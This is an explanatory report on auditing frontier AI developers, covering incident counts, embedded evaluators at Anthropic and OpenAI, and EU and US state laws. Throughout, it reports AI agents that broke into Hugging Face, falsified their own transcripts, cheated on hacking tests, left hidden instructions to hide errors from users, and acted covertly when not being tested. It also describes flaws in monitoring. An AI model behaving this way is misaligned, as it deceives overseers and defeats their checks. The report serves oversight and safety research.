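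Comparing developers by the number of incidents they report can also steer auditors away from those with poor monitoring. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year, and the first detects 80% of them while the second detects 20%. If both report everything they detect, the first reports 16 incidents and the second reports 4. An auditor who visits the developer with more reports will choose the first, although the second has just as many incidents and much worse monitoring. If the second developer also decides that half of the incidents it detects are too minor to report, the auditor will hear about only two.

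This also gives developers who want to avoid auditors a reason not to improve their monitoring. Better monitoring raises the number of reported incidents, as it does with workplace injury logs.

### Finding the incidents that nobody reports

Grading incidents by severity helps because the worst ones are harder to miss. If 2 of each developer's 20 incidents damage another company, the victims will probably notice, so the count for each developer will be about 2. But an auditor who waits for that kind of damage will start too late. A better scale would also count what the agents had gained the ability to do, such as reach the internet without permission or use administrator access.

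Under a rule like that, the unauthorised internet access around 26 May would have triggered a review more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The administrator access that staff discovered on 5 July would have given only six days' warning. After OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July, it took nine days to agree terms with the investigators, so even calling them in on 5 July might have been too late. OpenAI let hacking tests resume on 7 July. Severe triggers should therefore pause the activity until an independent reviewer has checked the repairs, and developers should agree on the terms of access before any incident.

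Near-miss logs would record smaller events that caused no damage, and what staff decided and why. One team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, on-call responders saw it in June, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it in July. A shared log might have let someone connect these sightings, much as a better record of small problems might have helped at Davis-Besse. Auditors should treat a long log as a sign of good monitoring and be suspicious of an empty one. Otherwise, staff will have a reason to leave things out.

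Whistleblowers can help when staff know about an incident but the company hasn't disclosed it. An employee who disagreed with the advice of 27 June could have told an outside auditor, if there had been a protected way to do so. Whistleblowing wouldn't help with incidents that nobody inside the company had noticed, and employees may stay quiet if they think they could lose their jobs for talking to evaluators.

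Random checks of logs can find those unnoticed incidents, and might have worked very well in this case. The section of OpenAI's software store that held the main message board contained about 20 million entries when staff copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent each other. From a random sample of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 90% came from agents cheating on hacking tasks. If that is right, an auditor who picked three of these remaining entries at random would have had at least a 99.9% chance of including one that came from cheating. The auditor would still have needed to choose that part of the store and understand what the entry meant. But briefly checking the systems agents share may sometimes reveal more than reading a few hundred of their transcripts.

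Auditors can also measure how much a developer's monitoring misses by staging harmless test incidents. In the example of the two developers, suppose the auditors stage 10 at each company, and the first detects 8 and the second detects 2. Dividing the reported incidents by these detection rates gives an estimate of 20 for both companies:

16 / 0.8 = 20 and 4 / 0.2 = 20

With only 10 tests, the second estimate is very uncertain. The true detection rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%, which would mean between 7 and 160 incidents. With 50 tests and 10 detections, the range would narrow to 12 to 40 incidents. The staged incidents would also have to resemble real ones, because a developer that easily catches the auditors' tests may still miss an agent that has found a new way to hide. Even so, the auditors could tell from the first 10 tests that the company with only four reports needed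 a visit.

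## Outside evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After OpenAI recognised its role in the Hugging Face break-in, it took nine days to agree terms with outside investigators. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems, could in principle have started the same day. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. By late November both companies had done so, on very different terms.

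### What an evaluator gains by already being inside

Most outside testers get a nearly finished model a week or two before release. An evaluator who already works inside the company and has access to its systems can follow a training run as it happens, sample its checkpoints, and ask an engineer why the reward rules changed. After an incident, the evaluator can read the logs before the company decides which ones to share.

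Inside access could also let evaluators see similar evidence at different developers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The evaluators could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 behaved as it did.

OpenAI tried embedding outside evaluators before either company made its promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, and a possible way for coding agents to act with their users' full permissions. The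 work took about 240 hours if both researchers were full time. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

The researchers worked under strict terms, accompanied by OpenAI staff and using company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in late October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose on their own whether it had done so.

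An embedded evaluator can start on an incident at once only if the original agreement covers incidents. The trial began the day after OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a METR researcher was already working with OpenAI during most of the nine days before the two organisations agreed terms for the incident investigation. But the researcher's agreed task was to test monitoring, so the investigation needed a separate agreement.

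### Two promises on 12 September

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. The evaluators would check that Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models' alignment during training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted every frontier developer to do the same, and evaluators to examine training processes as well as finished models.

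Amodei's reason was that developers write their own risk reports. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on social media the same day, calling "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and writing that "we will do the same". He didn't repeat Amodei's word "permanent", though his promise to do the same seems to include it.

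The phrase "employee-like access" is vague because employees differ in what they can access. A new engineer may be able to read most internal discussions but not copy model weights. Whether an evaluator has comparable access depends on the written terms, which set the systems and staff the evaluator can reach, how long the access lasts, and who controls publication.

### Anthropic's terms for Accenture and METR

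Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty's staff will evaluate models, assess their alignment, test safeguards, and carry out red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than five times the commitments that METR raised in six months. However, the money is for building capacity, and Accenture will also work for other developers, so it isn't a budget for auditing Anthropic.

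Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, but that many details were still being worked out. It acknowledged that no standards existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

The terms for METR were much more specific. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

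Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the model) are off limits. Excluding architecture could matter a great deal, because METR based its trust in companies' monitoring partly on how their models were designed in its four-company assessment. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share architecture, after internal approval, when the work requires it.

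METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders.

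Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for outside evaluators, and METR's are the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In October Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. This suggests Accenture's evaluators didn't yet have the access announced in September.

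METR's November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models began well before the embedding and was separate from it, according to the statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat quoted.

### OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a defined subject. The table follows the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research that thezvi quotes.

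| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Time and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
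| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers who can explain them | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Problems visible in a model's internal workings during training | Model internals, which its researchers analyse on Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

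OpenAI can redact confidential information before the evaluators publish, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi adds that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

All four agreements focus on whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, which makes sense after the Hugging Face attack. The choice of the largest training run for METR to examine is harder to judge. A large run is more likely to produce new abilities, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and a much smaller run could teach a model the same persistence.

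### Apollo's four claims as a plan for an audit

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions. Each is specific enough for an evaluator to work out in advance what would disprove it. The second and third columns below show examples of how to do this and are not part of Apollo's published plan.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it | After a new training run |
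|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Attempts that fooled a scorer earned more reward than honest ones | Reopen, because the tasks and rewards may have changed |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | A repeatable case of sabotage, or a deliberately planted saboteur that passes the tests | Reopen, because the model has changed |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the logs | Keep for the old model and dates, but start again for the new model |
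| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Subversive actions with no readable trace in the model's reasoning | Reopen, and also after any change to the monitoring |

To test the claim about training, evaluators need the rewards as well as the transcripts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Evaluators could compare the rewards for attempts containing such instructions with those for other attempts at the same tasks. If attempts with the instructions received higher rewards and became more common in later checkpoints, training probably encouraged the instructions. If those attempts stayed equally rare and received no extra reward, the instructions would still be worrying but would be little evidence against the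 claim. Apollo has access to the rewards, the reasoning and the intermediate checkpoints, so it should be able to make this comparison.

Claims based on testing are hard to establish because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes earlier work with Apollo in which special training reduced covert actions by o3 from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often suspected a test, and that covert actions increased when the researchers removed those suspicions from the models' reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

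The same study suggests a way to check the tests. The researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor. Further alignment training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts brought it back. Evaluators could give OpenAI's testers a model like this without telling them about the goal. If the testers didn't find it, their failure to find subversion in the real model would be much weaker evidence that there is none.

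Whether the claim about internal use holds depends on what counts as subversion and which models and dates the parties choose. Some agents in the July attack on Hugging Face falsified their own transcripts, which seems to count as subversion. But UA.News reports that Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods. If the agreed models and periods exclude the attack, the claim could pass despite this well-known counterexample.

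This claim also depends on the one about detection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model made one attempt at subversion during a given month, and that a search of the logs finds nothing. The chance that an attempt happened falls to about 2% if the search would catch 80% of attempts, but only to about 8% if it would catch 20%. Apollo plans to put both claims and the one about testing in its second report, which makes sense because they share much of the same evidence.

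A new training run can undo earlier good results even if it isn't meant to affect safety. In the 2025 study, a safety-trained model's deceptive actions increased again after researchers trained it further for performance alone. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, slightly longer than the roughly 110 days between major models that Gomez and colleagues cite. By the time the pilot's second report comes out, three of the four claims may need new evidence, and the fourth may cover a model OpenAI has replaced.

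### Using a safety case to choose what to check

Since September 2026, OpenAI has held that a safety case should precede any further frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI says the November assessments complement its safety cases, and Transluce has access to some of the documents.

An auditor can use a safety case as a list of things to test, some of them before training starts. Suppose a developer argues that a run will be safe for four reasons: agents can't reach the internet, software reads every transcript, staff will stop the run after a serious alert, and the rewards don't favour deception. Before the run, the auditor could try to reach the internet from an agent's environment, plant transcripts that contain known violations, and stage an alert at night. The auditor can fully test the argument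 about rewards only during the run, because nobody knows beforehand exactly which behaviour will be rewarded, and should therefore keep some time for checkpoints.

Staging an alert would be a good first check, given a past failure at OpenAI, where on-call staff saw no need to stop a hacking test after an alert in June 2026. If the developer then gave the agents a new tool halfway through the run, the auditor would return to the argument about internet access, since the tool might give them another way out.

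The developer writes the safety case and may not think of every danger. A safety case written in early May 2026 would probably not have mentioned agents leaving each other notes in a shared software store. An auditor therefore needs some time to look for problems that the safety case leaves out. Someone also has to check that the company finished the case before it started the run. It is not obvious who would do this, since thezvi points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

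### Narrow scope and approved interviewees

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object that it offers much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging tool. Reading those messages could help an evaluator find a problem that nobody had thought to put in a formal document, such as the message board that one OpenAI team noticed in May.

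OpenAI has acknowledged that the scope of METR's work is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. METR had also asked to study internal incidents, of which there may be many. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. A narrow scope helps in a first attempt, because six people are more likely to finish answering four questions than examining a whole company. But Altman promised employee-like access, which a set of short projects on agreed subjects doesn't provide.

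The rules on interviews are harder to defend. OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This usefully protects against silence about known problems, but it won't help if an employee never comes forward. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews.

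OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October makes this problem worse. Two of them say the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says it was breaches of its rules on sensitive information. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Korbak now calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly.

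Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the dismissals were justified. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining employees now know they could be fired for a mistake in sharing information with evaluators. Clear written protection for good-faith conversations would help evaluators whichever account is true.

### Commercial ties and familiarity

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest, because a critical report could put much more of its business at risk than the evaluation contract. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with AI partners including Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in the coming year.

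On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators not to be owned by a frontier developer, not to do other significant business with one, and not to be paid based on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic defends the choice by saying that the work is urgent and that it will use several evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* confirms that the deal isn't exclusive. A second evaluator would help most if it examined some of the same safeguards as Accenture, so that readers could compare the results.

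Nonprofits have faced similar suspicion. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, doubts that METR is independent, because some of the people who work for Anthropic or invest in it have links to METR. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund its work. Goodfire's position is less clear. thezvi compares its work to a contractor's, but also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

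Evaluators may also come to see things as their hosts do, even if no money changes hands. They share an office with people they like and depend on for explanations, and the company can decide not to invite them back. The Hugging Face investigators were on site for only six days, yet they admitted that concern about future invitations affected their editing. Reviews by colleagues who have never worked at the company could correct for this, but Clubic reports that METR's embedded team works in isolation and that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. This rule protects Anthropic's secrets but makes such reviews harder to get.

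The teams may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate. Six people working for four months have roughly 4,000 hours, nearly seven times the budget in the earlier planning example. That is probably enough to test a few well-chosen claims, but not to follow every training run, safeguard and decision at a company with thousands of employees.

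METR's team at Anthropic has to choose its subjects carefully, but it can look for early signs of trouble in many more places than Apollo can at OpenAI. Most of Apollo's choices are settled in advance, and it would need OpenAI's agreement to follow an unexpected lead into another model or period. Neither company had to accept evaluators on these terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators.

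## Laws that set audit dates and incident triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in by agreement, so either company could later narrow the terms or end the arrangement unless a law prevented it. The European Union and three American states now have rules for frontier developers, but the rules differ on timing. The EU requires developers to reassess a model when it changes significantly. Illinois requires a yearly audit. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but don't require an audit after one.

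### Evaluation points during development in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra mandatory duties on developers of models with "systemic risk" (broadly, those that match the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm). The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is optional, and developers can show that they comply with the Act by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

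A developer that signs the code has to write a safety framework with "trigger points" at which it will run short evaluations. It can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, or what tools the model can use. For example, it might run an automated hacking test each time training compute doubles and again whenever its agents get a new tool. These tests don't have to meet the code's full standard of rigour, so they can be quick enough to run on checkpoints. Their results help determine whether the developer has to investigate more broadly or deeply, up to a full risk assessment.

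The developer chooses its own trigger points but has to justify them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy of the framework. The code sets no minimum number of short tests, so a developer with a good argument for testing rarely could do so unless the AI Office objected.

Full assessments have firmer dates. A developer has to complete one before it releases a model, again when its reasons for thinking the model safe no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for its most capable released models. Each full assessment has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. As with the NRC's baseline inspections, a low risk estimate can't remove any of the four. But the developer can reuse the parts of an earlier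 assessment that it decides are still appropriate.

Independent outside evaluators must take part in the full assessment unless the model is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the developer only has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Because so few evaluators are available, developers might use the second exception often. The code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra.

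### When a developer has to update its model report

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being true. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach similar validity conditions to their conclusions, but in the model report the developer writes them.

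The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses of the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one. In the earlier invented chatbot example, the retrained version 4.2 and the permission to run programs would probably both count. Looser filters, which the code doesn't list, would meet the general test if the developer's explanation relied on the filters.

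The strictest deadline applies to deliberate changes that reach customers, for which the developer must finish the new assessment and updated report before release. For everything else, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. An agent that only the developer's own engineers use could therefore get a powerful new tool weeks before anyone updates a report, even though internal agents caused the worst incidents of 2026.

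A developer can also skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, a more capable model will come out within a month, or the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. Six months is a long interval when time horizons may grow 2.8-fold in that time. The code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements, tests that understate a model's abilities, and safeguards that fail, but it lets the developer decide how large the margin is. The AI Office could check whether the margin in each report was large enough to cover the improvement that followed, and ask for a larger one if it wasn't.

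The code doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as material. But it requires each update to have a version number and a list of changes, which should help officials notice when many small changes have added up to a large one.

Officials also receive at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test was like, but they are far too few to detect rare misbehaviour, and the developer is the one who draws them.

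### Incident deadlines that depend on severity

When a model contributes to a serious incident, the developer's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights; 10 days for a death; and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline may be shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach can spread before officials learn of it.

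The first report covers the basic facts and the response. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include a root-cause analysis. The developer writes this analysis itself, whereas METR's July 2026 proposal called for outsiders to investigate the cause and the planned repairs.

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in the day after it recognised that role, so a five-day limit wouldn't have made it disclose sooner. The delay came before OpenAI had detected the break-in.

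The code doesn't require a developer to report a near miss separately, but a near miss can be grounds for updating a model report or reviewing the whole safety framework. The unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May might have qualified, but someone at the company would still have had to recognise that it undermined the case for the model's safety.

### When the Commission can evaluate a model itself

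Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to evaluate a model for either of two reasons. The first is to check whether a developer is complying, if the documents the Commission has requested don't provide enough information. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can issue this alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

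The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code. The Commission's enforcement powers, which also include ordering a recall, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

This is the only event trigger in the laws discussed here that can lead to a compulsory outside evaluation without a report from the developer. The panel might act on published research, a victim's account or a pattern across several companies. However, an alert doesn't oblige the Commission to evaluate anything. The panel is also unlikely to learn about a problem that a company has told nobody about, so the power is most useful for dangers already visible from outside.

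### Three state laws and one compulsory audit

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and it largely follows the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. The reporting deadline is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

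Only Illinois adds an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

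The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The audit report has to describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The auditor doesn't have to test any model or judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer whose framework commits it to very little could pass by following it.

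The auditor gets all the "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The law does not explicitly give auditors the right to interview staff or run models, so they may have to negotiate for both. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the law doesn't define "financial interest", so it might not exclude a consulting firm that sells the developer's products, as Accenture does with Anthropic's. The EU code's test is broader, because it bars an independent evaluator from depending on the developer financially, operationally or through its management.

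Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. METR could not tell readers that much about some redactions in its four-company assessment. State officials, too, have a right only to a redacted report. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office receives model reports without redactions unless national security law requires them.

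California's law protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or a manager with authority over the problem, but it doesn't list outside auditors. Other whistleblower laws may apply, but after the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, employees may want clearer protection before they talk to an auditor. Employees in California who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

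### Who may act as a verifier

California has since passed two laws about auditors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, with a date of 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors. A public register would help developers find auditors and could help the state notice bad ones, but registration alone won't trigger another audit after a training run or an incident.

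Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told officials to study whether independent verification organisations would be feasible. In the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the federal government license these organisations. Six members from both parties introduced the bill in July 2026. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

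The bill would require large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. For very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, a licensed organisation would also assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. This would close the gap in the Illinois law, where a weak framework is easy to comply with.

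To get a licence under the bill, a verifier would also have to explain how it will update its methods as AI capabilities change, and it could lose the licence if those methods became obsolete. It could also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it might also lead them to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

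Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so verifiers can change their tests without waiting for Congress. That flexibility depends on officials who can tell a good method from a bad one. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list technical competence, independence, secure handling of information and the legal authority to act among the things a government needs to use developers' safety reports. They warn that governments will need considerable time and talent to build these.

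Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a federal official would also have to write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification". Auditors have no agreed test for this, so even imperfect official criteria would be valuable. But the bill defines the term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, so more training inside the company might not count.

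The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) presents the bill as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Illinois has partly prepared for such a standard by letting developers choose to comply with a federal law instead of its own if state officials find that the federal law has equivalent standards, including independent audits.

| Law | What starts scrutiny | Deadline | Who chooses the scope | After an incident |
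|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Trigger points, releases, material changes and incidents | Before release, then usually every six months for the most capable models; 2 to 15 days for incident reports | The developer, but four risks are compulsory | A report, and a new assessment if the incident undermines the case for safety |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Too little information about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | None | The Commission | Possibly an evaluation by the Commission or its experts |
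| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | No audit | A report only |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | No audit | A report only |
| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar, or a critical safety incident | An audit every year from 2028; 72 hours for incident reports | The law sets the subject, the developer writes the framework and the auditor chooses the methods | A report only, though the next yearly audit may cover the response |
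| California SB 813 | New frontier models | 1 January 2028 | Organisations that the state designates do the assessing | The assessments concern new models |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The calendar, or a critical safety incident | A yearly audit, starting within a year of the bill becoming law | The developer's framework for audits; federal minimum rules for assessments of very large developers | A report, even if nobody is hurt |

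### One break-in under four sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2028, a developer's AI agent leaves its test environment during a training run. It uses a stolen password to enter a storage company's system and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is small. The developer is large enough for the state laws to apply, and it has signed the EU code. At noon on 10 March, its staff establish that their agent was responsible.

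If the breach is serious, the EU code requires the developer to send a first report by 15 March. The code applies even though the model was still in training, because it covers a model's whole life. If the problem is still unresolved, the developer must send an update by 12 April. If it finishes its repairs on 1 May, its final report, including the root cause, is due by 30 June.

The unreleased model probably has no model report to update. But if the developer already sells a similar model, the incident can be grounds for reassessing the model on sale. Of these rules, this one comes closest to an event-triggered audit, because outside evaluators normally take part in a full assessment. However, the developer decides whether the incident is serious enough and has no fixed date for the reassessment. The evaluators would test the model's risks rather than investigate why the staff took nine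 days to notice the break-in, although the AI Office could ask about that separately.

In Illinois, the developer probably doesn't have to file an incident report. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Copying a few files from a storage company falls far below that threshold.

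The answer could change if the agent had also falsified its logs to deceive the developer. Deception that defeats a developer's monitoring is reportable even without an injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the deception met those conditions, the developer would have to report it by noon on 13 March. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

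California's definition is nearly the same, so the developer would again have to report only if the deception qualified, in which case the report would be due by 25 March. New York's law is very similar to the other two, which suggests the same result with a deadline of 13 March. A developer could therefore have no duty to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in any of the three states, although the falsified transcripts in that case might have met the test for deception. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

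Illinois officials have to review any report they receive, but the law doesn't require them to order an audit. The yearly auditor might later check whether the developer followed its own procedure for incidents, but that check could be almost a year away if the last audit had just finished. Meanwhile, the state might learn something from the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers normally send every three months, although the developers write those too.

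Kolt and colleagues describe the missing step, in which officials who receive safety information decide how to respond. The officials can consult specialists, ask the developer for more information, or request further evaluations, including with independent auditors. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to report near misses. A state could adopt this step by letting its officials order an audit of limited scope after a serious report, with a deadline for starting it.

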